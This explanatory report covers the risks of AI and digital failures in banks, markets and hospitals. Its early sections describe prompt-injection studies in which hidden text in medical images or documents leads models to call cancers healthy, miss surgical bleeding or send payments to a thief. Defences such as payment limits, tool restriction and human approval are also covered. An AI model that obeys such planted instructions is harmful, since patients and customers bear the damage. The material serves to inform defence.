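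The weakness is hard to remove because a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's document as one stream of input. Developers train models to give the operator priority, but training only makes this likely. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers indirect injection often more pressing than poisoning for agents and document-retrieval tools already in use. Injection is also quicker, because a poisoner has to wait until someone trains a model on the data.

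Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, made 594 of these attacks on four models. They used 18 medical images, three of each of six types, from liver scans to photographs of skin. All showed confirmed cancers that were easy to see. The researchers told the models to describe the organ but report that it looked healthy. They put this instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in the image before it, sometimes in tiny or faint writing that a person would easily overlook.

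| Model | Cancers missed without the attack | Cancers missed with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These general-purpose models were already poor at the task, and 18 images is a small sample, but the increase was statistically significant for every model. Faint writing worked about as well as plain writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models.

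The team then tried to defend the models by instructing them to answer ethically, by having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for malicious content, and by doing both. None of these defenses worked for three of the models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. It isn't surprising that the second copy did so little, since it had the same weakness as the first.

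Conversations with patients were at least as easy to manipulate. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 dialogues between patients and commercial models. Their attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials. They also succeeded in 91.7% of trials in the scenarios with the greatest potential harm, including giving pregnant women drugs such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

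*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, July 2026) tested four models on 100 video clips of operations and other procedures, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a surgical sponge. Misleading text in the prompt reduced GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy from 65% to 21%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, but the same attack still reduced its accuracy from 80% to 45%. A false caption shown throughout the clip reduced Gemini's accuracy to 50%, and one shown only at the start reduced it to 71%.

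False captions could also cause false alarms. On clips without bleeding, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL fell from 70% to 3% when the caption falsely described bleeding. Zhang and colleagues tried making the models assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. On clips with bleeding that were captioned as having none, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%, so a hospital can't assume that step-by-step reasoning will protect against false captions.

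The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may do better or worse. It is unclear whether models made for medicine are safer. *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, 2025) describes the security of such models as largely unexplored.

A hospital can check where a document or image came from before a model processes it. This blocks files from unknown senders, but a file from a genuine sender may still have been altered. Clusmann and colleagues point out that many scans come from outside clinics, some of them on unprotected discs.

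### Attacks outside the laboratory

Confirmed cases of adversarial attacks are scarce. In 2019 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare, though they called cruder manipulation such as upcoding extremely common. The later experiments on poisoning and prompt injection aren't confirmed cases, because the researchers attacked their own test systems and no patients were involved. The well-documented manipulation in finance also uses older methods, such as splitting deposits.

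There may be no known cases because there has been little to attack, since few firms in the British survey let agents move money or approve outcomes for customers. Victims may also not notice attacks. If someone alters the image of a mole that specialists would disagree about anyway, the wrong diagnosis looks like an ordinary mistake. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare, and the laboratory success rates don't measure how often anyone tries.

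### What an agent has permission to do

An agent's *permissions* are the data it can read and the actions it can take. The damage an attacker can do depends more on these permissions than on the agent's accuracy. An attacker who takes control of an agent that can read only one customer's balance learns that balance, but if the agent can change phone numbers and send payments for every customer, the attacker can empty accounts.

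Better accuracy makes each attack less likely to work, but the attacker can try more often. Suppose that a bank's agent follows one hidden instruction in a hundred, and that a fraudster uploads 300 documents. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the bank then improves the agent tenfold, so that it follows one in a thousand, the chance falls to 26%, but the fraudster can restore it to 95% by uploading 3,000 documents. In practice the attempts won't be independent. A document that has worked once will probably work again, which helps the fraudster.

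A limit on payments doesn't have this problem. If the bank's payment system stops the agent from sending more than £5,000 a day, the fraudster can take at most £5,000 a day through it, even if the agent follows every hidden instruction. Ordinary software that the agent can't change has to enforce the limit, because a hidden instruction may override a limit that is only written into the agent's instructions. Someone who breaks into the payment system itself, perhaps using AI to find a flaw in the software, could still get round the limit.

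Thapa and colleagues call the reach of a failure its "consequence radius". They judge that the most effective defences rarely change only the model, and they favour controls around it that reduce this radius. They base this on a literature review, not a measured comparison.

*AgentDojo* (2024), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, tests a defence on tasks that include managing a simulated bank account. The agent selects the tools it needs before it reads any outside material, and can't use any others afterwards. That stops a hidden instruction from making the agent send money when its job is to summarise a letter. It doesn't help when the job is to pay a bill, because the agent needs the payment tool and a forged bill can name the thief's account.

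The bank can require a person to approve such payments. The approver should see the account number and amount that the payment system will use, since a manipulated agent may also write a misleading summary. Approval is limited protection because people under time pressure tend to accept a recommendation that looks routine, and someone who has approved 500 genuine bills will probably approve the forged one that follows. If the bank required approval only above a certain sum, thieves would stay below it, as money launderers do with deposits, so the bank needs the daily limit as well. The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) calls for tests under manipulation, which may reveal such gaps before a thief finds them.

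Separate permissions also make an agent easier to stop safely, because the bank can withdraw the agent's access to payments and still let it answer questions.

Limiting a tool's permissions offers much less protection when the tool only gives advice. The models that Clusmann and colleagues tested couldn't order a drug or alter a record, yet a false report of a healthy liver could delay a patient's treatment if a doctor believed it. The damage depends on how readily staff act on the output. A hospital can have a radiologist read every scan before seeing the AI's report, but it then loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

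## How can automated decisions disturb a whole market?

A bank can cap what each of its trading programs may spend, but these caps don't protect the market price. If too many programs sell at once, the price can collapse even though each program stays within its limits and works as its owner intended. Testing one program on its own can't reveal this danger, because it comes from how the programs react to each other.

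### How a fall in price feeds itself

Many investors have to sell when prices fall, especially if they have borrowed. For example, a hypothetical fund owns £100 million of shares and owes £75 million, and its lender requires the debt to stay at or below 75% of the shares' value. If prices fall 2%, the shares are worth £98 million and the debt is 76.5% of their value. To get back to 75%, the fund has to sell £6 million of shares, three times its £2 million loss, and use the proceeds to repay the lender. That leaves £69 million of debt against £92 million of shares. In what economists call a *fire sale*, these forced sales lower the price a little further, which may push another fund over its own limit.

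How far the price falls depends partly on how similar the sellers' rules are. Suppose that ten funds hold the same share, and that each would lower its price by 0.3% of the starting value by selling. Bad news then takes 2% off the price. If all ten funds have a rule to sell after a 2% fall, they all sell, and the total fall is

2% + (10 × 0.3%) = 5%

If one fund sells after a 2% fall, another after 4%, another after 6% and so on, only the first sells, because the fall stops at 2.3%, well short of the next trigger.

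But the rules have to differ by more than the effect of each sale, as a few variations on the example show.

| Falls at which the ten funds sell | Effect of each sale | Funds that sell | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 2% | 0.3% | 10 | 5% |
| 2%, 4%, 6% and so on | 0.3% | 1 | 2.3% |
| 2%, 2.2%, 2.4% and so on | 0.3% | 10 | 5% |
| 2%, 4%, 6% and so on | 2% | 10 | 22% |

The last row has the same widely spaced rules as the second, but in a market with few buyers. A market is *liquid* when enough people are waiting to trade near the current price that a sale hardly moves it. With fewer buyers, each sale lowers the price more, and the price falls all the way down under the same rules that contained the fall on a calm day. A fund manager who checked the rules in a calm month would have found nothing wrong.

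People can cause a fire sale without computers. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, some hedge funds sold British government bonds that they had bought with borrowed money. Their net borrowing against these bonds fell by 21%, or £19 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, the Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, judged that the funds' sales had amplified movements in the bond market, although the market had absorbed them. The Committee was worried that a small number of heavily indebted funds were following similar strategies. It did not attribute their sales to AI.

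### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Automation can make this process happen within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5% to 6% and then rebounded almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the staffs of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the event. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's executive summary, which describes the sequence almost second by second.

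Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and was worth about $50,000 at the time. The value of the buy orders waiting in that market fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. When the company made a sale at least as large within the previous year, it used some manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

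A volume rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell quickly and rarely hold much for long. They bought some of the fund's first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell 3% in those four minutes.

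Few other buyers appeared, and the high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By the fund's rule, that trading alone called for

0.09 × 27,000 = 2,430

further sales, about twelve times as many contracts as the high-frequency traders had actually taken off the market. The price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. By then the waiting buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

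At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how it works. Some investors leave *stop orders*, which become active when the price reaches a chosen level. The safeguard triggers when a chain of these orders would move the price by more than six index points, a little over half a percent at that day's prices. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then holds an auction to set a new starting price.

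The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting traders supply the liquidity that the market needed. The exchange had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and buyers might have come anyway at such a low price, but the timing supports its account. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so it didn't cause the recovery. Because buyers had returned, the price rose even as the program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in six minutes, more than it had sold during the fall.

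### When each firm stops for its own protection

For many shares, the worst came after the pause. The firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell them had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. This is fail-safe for each firm on its own, since a firm that has stopped trading can't make its position worse. But so many firms withdrew or cut back at once that some shares had almost no buyers left.

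Staff then had to work out whether the prices they saw were real or came from faulty data. Some firms switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their traders could follow only a few shares. Sell orders kept arriving, many of them stop orders from small investors triggered by falling prices. Some were matched with *stub quotes*, prices far from the market that firms posted only because they had to quote something. As a result, shares traded for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

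The exchange's pause held back both buyers and sellers and gave new orders time to build up, whereas the firms' own stops removed potential buyers without holding back other people's sell orders. A bank that switches off a faulty trading program protects itself, but if its rivals use similar programs with similar limits, they may all stop trading when the market most needs them. After the crash, the SEC introduced circuit breakers that would pause trading in an S&P 500 share for everyone.

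### The dispute over causes

The programs in this account followed fixed rules that people had written, rather than rules learned from data. The regulators did not find that the fund's program had malfunctioned, whereas the trading firm Knight Capital's software did malfunction in 2012. The Flash Crash is therefore evidence that automated trading can destabilise a market, but not that AI would make this more likely.

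How much the fund's sale mattered is also disputed. Several market participants denied that it was the cause, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. The exchange pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. The regulators' figures seem to support the doubters. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the investors whom the regulators classed as "fundamental", who trade to build up or reduce a lasting position, sold over 80,000 contracts net. The fund accounted for less than half of these, about 35,000.

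The same figures can also support the regulators. Fundamental buyers took about 50,000 contracts in those 13 minutes. Without the fund, sales would have been about 45,000, leaving no excess for the high-frequency traders to pass among themselves. This assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way, which is doubtful, since some buyers may have bought only because the price had fallen.

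Kirilenko and colleagues examined a different suspicion, that high-frequency traders had started to behave abnormally. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side, and classified the accounts by how they traded on the first three days. High-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and this relationship between their holdings and the price was the same during the crash as before it. Slower intermediaries, whom the researchers call market makers, normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash.

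Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. They had never been willing to hold much more, but nobody needed them to until an unusually large seller arrived. This fits the last row of the invented example, where the rules stay the same and a shortage of buyers causes the collapse. A regulator who had inspected the high-frequency programs the week before would therefore probably have seen nothing unusual.

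The study isn't fully independent of the official account, because its authors had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the regulators based part of their narrative on an early version of it. In separate analyses of the fund's orders, Nanex, a market-data company, argued that none were designed to trade immediately, which would suggest that the fund waited for buyers and did not force the price down, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half were.

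Manipulation may also have contributed. In 2015 the American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with trying to push the price down by placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing, but how much his orders added to the crash remains disputed. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

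### The argument that AI makes traders more alike

The traders of 2010 at least used programs that different people had written for different purposes. Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey argued in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) that AI could reduce this variety, because firms would train their models on the same data, choose similar designs, and hire people with similar training. Language models strengthen the argument, since a few companies build the models that many firms would use. Depending on one supplier is dangerous well beyond trading, but in a market it can also hurt firms that use other suppliers, because anyone who holds the same shares loses money when the price falls.

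Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, who have written several papers on AI and financial crises, are more concerned with speed. In a crisis, whoever sells first gets the best price, so an AI system that expects others to sell has a reason to sell before them. Because it can do so at once, a crisis that once took days might take minutes or hours. They also expect AI to calm many smaller disturbances, when it calculates that waiting will be profitable. If they are right, AI could make markets calmer in most years but more volatile in a few, and a long calm period would give regulators little evidence about the danger.

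In April 2025 the Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI trading might lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. Breeden made a related point about agents in her 2026 speech, and added that the problem would be worse if the agents' objectives drifted from the original ones.

Traders can act alike for two reasons. They may *herd*, which means copying what others do even though their own information points the other way. They may also reach the same decision separately because they read the same news in the same way. Either could produce what the first row of the table describes, but a safeguard against copying would not prevent the second.

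The mathematics of averaging shows why shared mistakes are so much worse than independent ones. Suppose that *n* traders each estimate a share's value with a typical error of σ, and that the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If 100 traders make independent errors (ρ = 0), their average estimate is off by only a tenth as much as one trader's, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. If their errors are correlated with ρ = 0.25, the average is off by about half as much as one trader's estimate, and adding more traders cannot bring that below half. A market full of AI traders would therefore not correct a mistake their models share.

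### Experiments with language-model traders

In 2025 economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tested whether AI herds by repeating an experiment first done with people. In the experiment, traders take turns to buy an asset, sell it or do nothing. Each receives a private signal about the asset's value, white for good news and blue for bad, and can see what earlier traders did. A trader who sells despite a white signal, because most earlier traders have sold, is herding. The economists replaced the people with 32 simulated traders, using Llama 3, Nova Pro and two versions of Claude.

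The AI traders herded less than the people had, which suggests that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles caused by imitation. But they weren't perfectly rational, and the economists thought the AI traders had inherited some human habits. In one version of the experiment, the price adjusted slowly to new information, so following the crowd could be the sensible choice, and herding less wouldn't necessarily mean trading better.

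This evidence is about whether traders copy one another, and it has little bearing on shared reactions. The experimenters gave each trader its own signal, and those signals could differ. In a real market, thousands of AI traders would read the same central bank announcement. If they all trusted their own reading and all read it as bad news, they would sell together without copying one another. The experimenters also averaged the four models' responses, so the simulation did not test how much different models disagree.

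Other experiments test for bubbles in laboratory markets. The experimenter typically fixes what an asset will pay, so its proper value is known, yet people often bid the price far above that value before it crashes. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compares people with standard language models in such a market. The models' prices stayed closer to the asset's proper value, without the large bubbles that people produce. However, Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that AI agents in a simulated auction showed behavioural patterns also seen in human investors. The two studies used different set-ups, so their results may not conflict, but together they make it risky to say that AI traders in general are calmer than people. A market made up only of cautious agents will also look calm because every trader in it is cautious, which wouldn't be true of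 a mixed market.

*The downside of AI for investment analysis*, a newsletter article, describes a more direct test of similarity by Andrew Lo of MIT and his colleagues. They gave seven language models 64 scenarios for a share, varying its recent price movement, valuation, volatility and analysts' opinions. They compared the models' estimates of how far the share was from its fair value. More capable models changed their answers less when the inputs changed. According to the article, this suggests that investors who rely on AI will increasingly make the same choices.

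That may be true of what they buy, but the effect on a crash is less clear. As the article describes it, the test measured how much each model's answers varied between scenarios, not how much different models agreed. A model that hardly reacts to a fall in price also wouldn't add to a fire sale. The danger would come if its users all owned the same shares and something else, such as a lender's limit, forced them to sell.

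AI models have traded very differently from one another in public contests. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports on Alpha Arena, in which eight leading models traded American technology shares in four two-week contests. Each model started each contest with $10,000. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money. Given the same prompt, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. In the latest run, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini would also bet on falling ones.

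These contests aren't rigorous, and a few weeks of trading may not reveal a model's lasting tendencies. The sums were also far too small to move the price of a large technology share, so the contests couldn't have produced a loop like the one in 2010. Still, they are evidence against the claim that models trained on similar text must trade alike. But variety between models protects a market only if investors are spread across several of them. If most funds chose whichever model had done best last year, they would all trade the way it does.

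Backtests, which replay past prices to see how a strategy would have done, have the same limitation. According to Business Standard's *JPMorgan's AI agents outperform 60/40 portfolio in historical backtests*, JPMorgan tested eight agents that moved money between shares and bonds as the economic outlook changed. Over two decades of data, all eight beat a fixed portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds after allowing for risk. The best earned an extra 0.7 percentage points a year. But the agents' trades can't affect past prices. If one fund sells shares when the outlook worsens, it may avoid a loss. If hundreds do so on the same day, their selling causes the fall they are trying to avoid, and most get a worse price than in the backtest. A language model may also have learned from its training text how those two decades turned out. JPMorgan's strategists warned against trusting such results uncritically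 and said they were wary of handing the decisions to an agent.

Central banks are now building a simulation that could fill part of this gap. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In its simulated market, some portfolio managers will follow fixed rules and others will use language models. The researchers will compare how the managers interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints over time. The project's aims include finding out what makes the managers' decisions similar, whether the managers amplify a shock under stress, and which interventions change their behaviour.

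The partners have announced the design but no findings so far. The comparison with fixed rules matters because ten identical rules can also cause a crash, as in the invented example, so a crash among AI managers wouldn't by itself show that AI caused it. The simulation will be less useful for predicting the size of a real crash, which depends on how many buyers remain when prices fall. The researchers have to decide how to simulate this.

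### How much trading AI does now

For now, this is mostly a question about the future. At its March 2026 meeting, the Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that the financial system had adopted advanced AI (complex deep-learning, generative and agentic systems) in a way that would present systemic risk. According to the meeting record, published in April, the committee saw little sign of firms using these systems for core trading and investment, or to decide on loans and insurance. One main reason was that firms thought the systems were too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to outweigh the risks.

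In July the Committee still thought, as Breeden did, that trading firms were using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks. It considered cyber-attacks a more immediate danger from the latest AI than effects on markets, some of which it called speculative. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while, though they have an obvious interest in thinking so.

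These judgements are about advanced AI, and simpler automated trading is still as capable of causing a flash crash as it was in 2010. The judgements could also become outdated quickly, because the Committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, once AI improved enough to change firms' view of its costs and benefits. In July it said this might happen if AI systems began to beat older models in tests, which might lead firms to rely on them directly for trading. The tests would probably include backtests, which can't measure what happens when everyone adopts the same system.

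Firms' own caution also does not reliably protect the market. The Committee pointed out that a firm deciding whether to deploy agents may not consider the harm to others, such as a market more prone to sharp movements. In the invented example, each of the ten funds causes only 0.3 points of the 5% fall and might reasonably consider its selling rule prudent. The Bank of England is therefore asking whether regulators could see such behaviour building up across firms and intervene in time. Its staff are also studying agents in trading and payments in more detail.

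## How does a digital failure spread through a hospital and beyond it?

Hospital departments affect one another mostly through delays, whereas trading programs affect one another through prices. A patient often can't move to the next stage of care without a test result or a free bed, so a fault in one computer system can delay patients who don't directly need that system.

In an invented example, a hospital's laboratory system fails at eight in the morning. The machines that analyse blood still work, but staff have to read off the results and phone them to the wards, so results take four hours instead of one. On one ward, six patients whom doctors had hoped to send home before lunch need a normal blood test first, so their beds stay full until the evening. The six patients who should have moved into those beds stay in the emergency department, where new arrivals wait longer and ambulance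 crews queue to hand over their patients. The hospital then goes on *diversion*, asking ambulances to go elsewhere, and the next hospital starts to fill up.

The evidence for this sequence comes from cyber-attacks and a faulty software update, not AI failures. These events show how hospitals react when they lose digital tools, but they probably overstate the effect of losing AI alone, since a hospital without its AI usually still has its records.

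*When all computers shut down* describes a teaching hospital that lost every computer system in an attack. Surgery, emergency visits and occupied beds dropped sharply in the first week, but births, heart catheterisations and outpatient visits did not fall. Activity began to recover in the second week, rising by 30% when the health records and laboratory system returned and by 50% when the archive of scans did. The drop in occupied beds suggests that the affected hospital's beds stay full only until it starts turning patients away, after which the shortage of beds moves to neighbouring hospitals.

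### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its software for protecting computers from attack. Windows computers that installed the update crashed, and staff had to repair each one by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals that used Epic's health records. The researchers already ran a monitoring system for ransomware attacks, which checked every few hours whether hospitals' internet services responded.

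Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a disruption that the system could detect. The researchers classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, access to scans, and portals where staff look up patients' records. Another 169, such as staff rotas, supported hospital operations. More than half were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% of the outages lasted more than 48 hours.

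Some services fail on any day, so the researchers compared the outage with the two weeks before it. The interfaces that let other programs read health records had failed an average of six times a day, but they failed 128 times on 19 July. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, though the count of affected hospitals could still be too low or too high. A scan from outside can't detect a crashed bedside computer that offers no service on the internet, or tell whether staff had another way to reach the same records. The study did not measure what happened to patients.

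### Ransomware and deaths in hospital

The evidence about patients is better for *ransomware*, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched attacks on American hospitals with claims data from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%.

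The absolute increase is about one extra death per 100 of these patients, on top of the three or four expected, judging by an earlier draft of *Hacked to Pieces?* by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay. That draft covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, reports the economists' estimate of the total as 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients, or roughly one a month.

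Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, which was the economists' main difficulty. To correct for this, they measured the gap in deaths between these two groups at attacked hospitals and subtracted the same gap at other hospitals. In the draft, the result depended on which other hospitals they used. Deaths rose by 36% compared with hospitals attacked later, but by 21% compared with hospitals in the same state, and the 21% result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

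The draft also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who would otherwise have died soon after leaving may have died in hospital instead, or the data may have been too noisy to show a difference. The evidence that ransomware kills patients is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the effect is less certain than the narrow published range suggests.

### The hospitals next door

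According to the draft, emergency visits across a whole local market hardly changed during an attack, so neighbouring hospitals must have taken nearly all the patients the attacked hospital lost. Only about 4% of American hospitals were attacked in those six years, but the attacks affected a quarter of hospital markets.

In May 2021 ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego County for four weeks. These hospitals normally handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied the two emergency departments of a neighbouring organisation whose own computers worked normally.

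| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 |
| Median stay, patients sent home | 290 minutes | 307 minutes |
| Median stay, patients admitted to hospital | 614 minutes | 822 minutes |

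Visits rose by only 15%, but patients who needed a hospital bed spent 34% longer in the emergency department. The stays of patients who went home lengthened by just 6%, which suggests that the main bottleneck was beds on the wards. The effect on crowding follows from a simple rule:

patients present at one time = arrivals per day × length of stay in days

The two departments admitted 1,614 patients in the four weeks before the attack and 1,722 during it. Based on the median stays in the table, the number of these patients in the departments at any moment rose from about 25 to about 35, though this is a rough estimate because the rule properly uses the mean stay. The departments therefore had about ten fewer spaces for everyone else, although their own computers had not failed. The combined diversion time of all the county's hospitals also rose, from a median of 27 hours a day to 47.

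Stroke care was disrupted less. Confirmed strokes at the two departments rose from 22 to 47, but patients reached a brain scanner as quickly as before. Staff seem to have prioritized the most urgent patients while the others waited longer.

Visits were still at 239 a day in the four weeks after the attack, so some of the increase may have had another cause, such as people returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased. The study compared one organisation with itself over time, with no comparison group elsewhere.

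Evidence on deaths at neighbouring hospitals conflicts. Straw and colleagues cite a study of hospitals near an attacked one, where the share of patients who survived an out-of-hospital cardiac arrest with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. A few patients can change such figures a great deal, and the economists' draft found no rise in deaths among Medicare patients at neighbouring hospitals. In rural areas, the nearest neighbour may be too far away to help quickly. Another study in the review found that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times as far from attacked rural hospitals as from attacked urban ones.

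A shorter interruption may do less damage. The WannaCry ransomware infected British hospitals in 2017, but defenders halted it within a day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week, but total activity across the National Health Service did not change significantly. Dameff and colleagues note that the analysis found no difference in deaths.

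### Synnovis and Change Healthcare

A hospital can lose an essential service without any fault in its own computers. On 3 June 2024 criminals launched a cyber attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Surgeons can't safely begin many operations without blood tests or matched blood. By late September the two worst-affected hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). They were still postponing procedures because of the attack in its sixteenth week, when they postponed eleven.

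The attack was obvious from the first day, but the number of patients harmed took longer to establish, and the first official count proved too low. In November 2024 the local health authority reported five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none of severe harm. Data that Bloomberg News later obtained included two cases of severe harm, 11 of moderate harm and more than 120 of low harm, according to Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm*. In June 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack, and that a long wait for a blood test was one of several contributing factors, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*.

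A digital failure at one company can leave many hospitals short of cash. Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American hospitals and insurers. It handles 15 billion transactions a year, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). When criminals disabled much of its system on 21 February 2024, hospitals could still treat patients, but many couldn't send the bills. They still had to pay for wages and drugs. If a hospital normally collects and spends $2 million a day but receives only half of that, it will use up a $30 million reserve in a month.

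AHA (2024) surveyed about 1,000 hospitals in March and found that 94% had suffered financially and more than 80% had cash-flow problems. Of those with cash-flow problems, nearly 60% put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that almost 40% of hospitals said delays in getting insurers to approve treatments in advance made it harder for patients to get care. The AHA lobbies for hospitals, and hospitals in trouble had more reason to answer, so the percentages may be too high for hospitals in general.

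Fallbacks helped less than hospitals needed. In the same survey, 67% said it was difficult or very difficult to switch to another company that processes claims. Workarounds were only somewhat successful for 81% and unsuccessful for 11%. AHA adds that the impact varied with a hospital's cash reserves, its alternative suppliers and its reliance on Change Healthcare. Cash reserves give a hospital time to find another way to submit claims.

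### A backlog of scans

An AI outage could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Suppose that 17 scans an hour arrive in a radiology department, and that staff can read 20 an hour with AI and 15 without it. (The numbers are invented.) If the AI fails for 12 hours, the backlog grows by two scans an hour to

12 × (17 − 15) = 24

Once the AI is working again after a 12-hour fault, staff clear only three more scans an hour than arrive. The backlog therefore lasts another eight hours, which brings the department's total disruption to 20 hours.

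The recovery time depends heavily on how busy the department is.

| Scans arriving per hour | Unread after 12 hours | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | None |
| 16 | 12 | 3 hours |
| 17 | 24 | 8 hours |
| 18 | 36 | 18 hours |
| 19 | 48 | 48 hours |

Suppose the staff of a hospital department can read 20 scans an hour with the help of AI, and their manager accepts 19. This is efficient on a normal day, but it uses up nearly all the capacity that the AI added, so after a 12-hour outage the department needs another two days to catch up. The department couldn't have accepted this many scans before it had the AI, so staff who go back to working without it can't keep up as they did before.

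Staff can protect urgent patients by reading their scans first, as the San Diego departments apparently did for strokes. If the failed AI also sorted the queue by urgency, staff have to sort it by hand, which leaves less time for reading scans.

### Recalls of AI devices

There is little public information about failures in clinical AI. Recalls are among the few failures that researchers can count. In the United States, a manufacturer can carry out a recall by correcting a product where it is, so hospitals don't necessarily stop using it.

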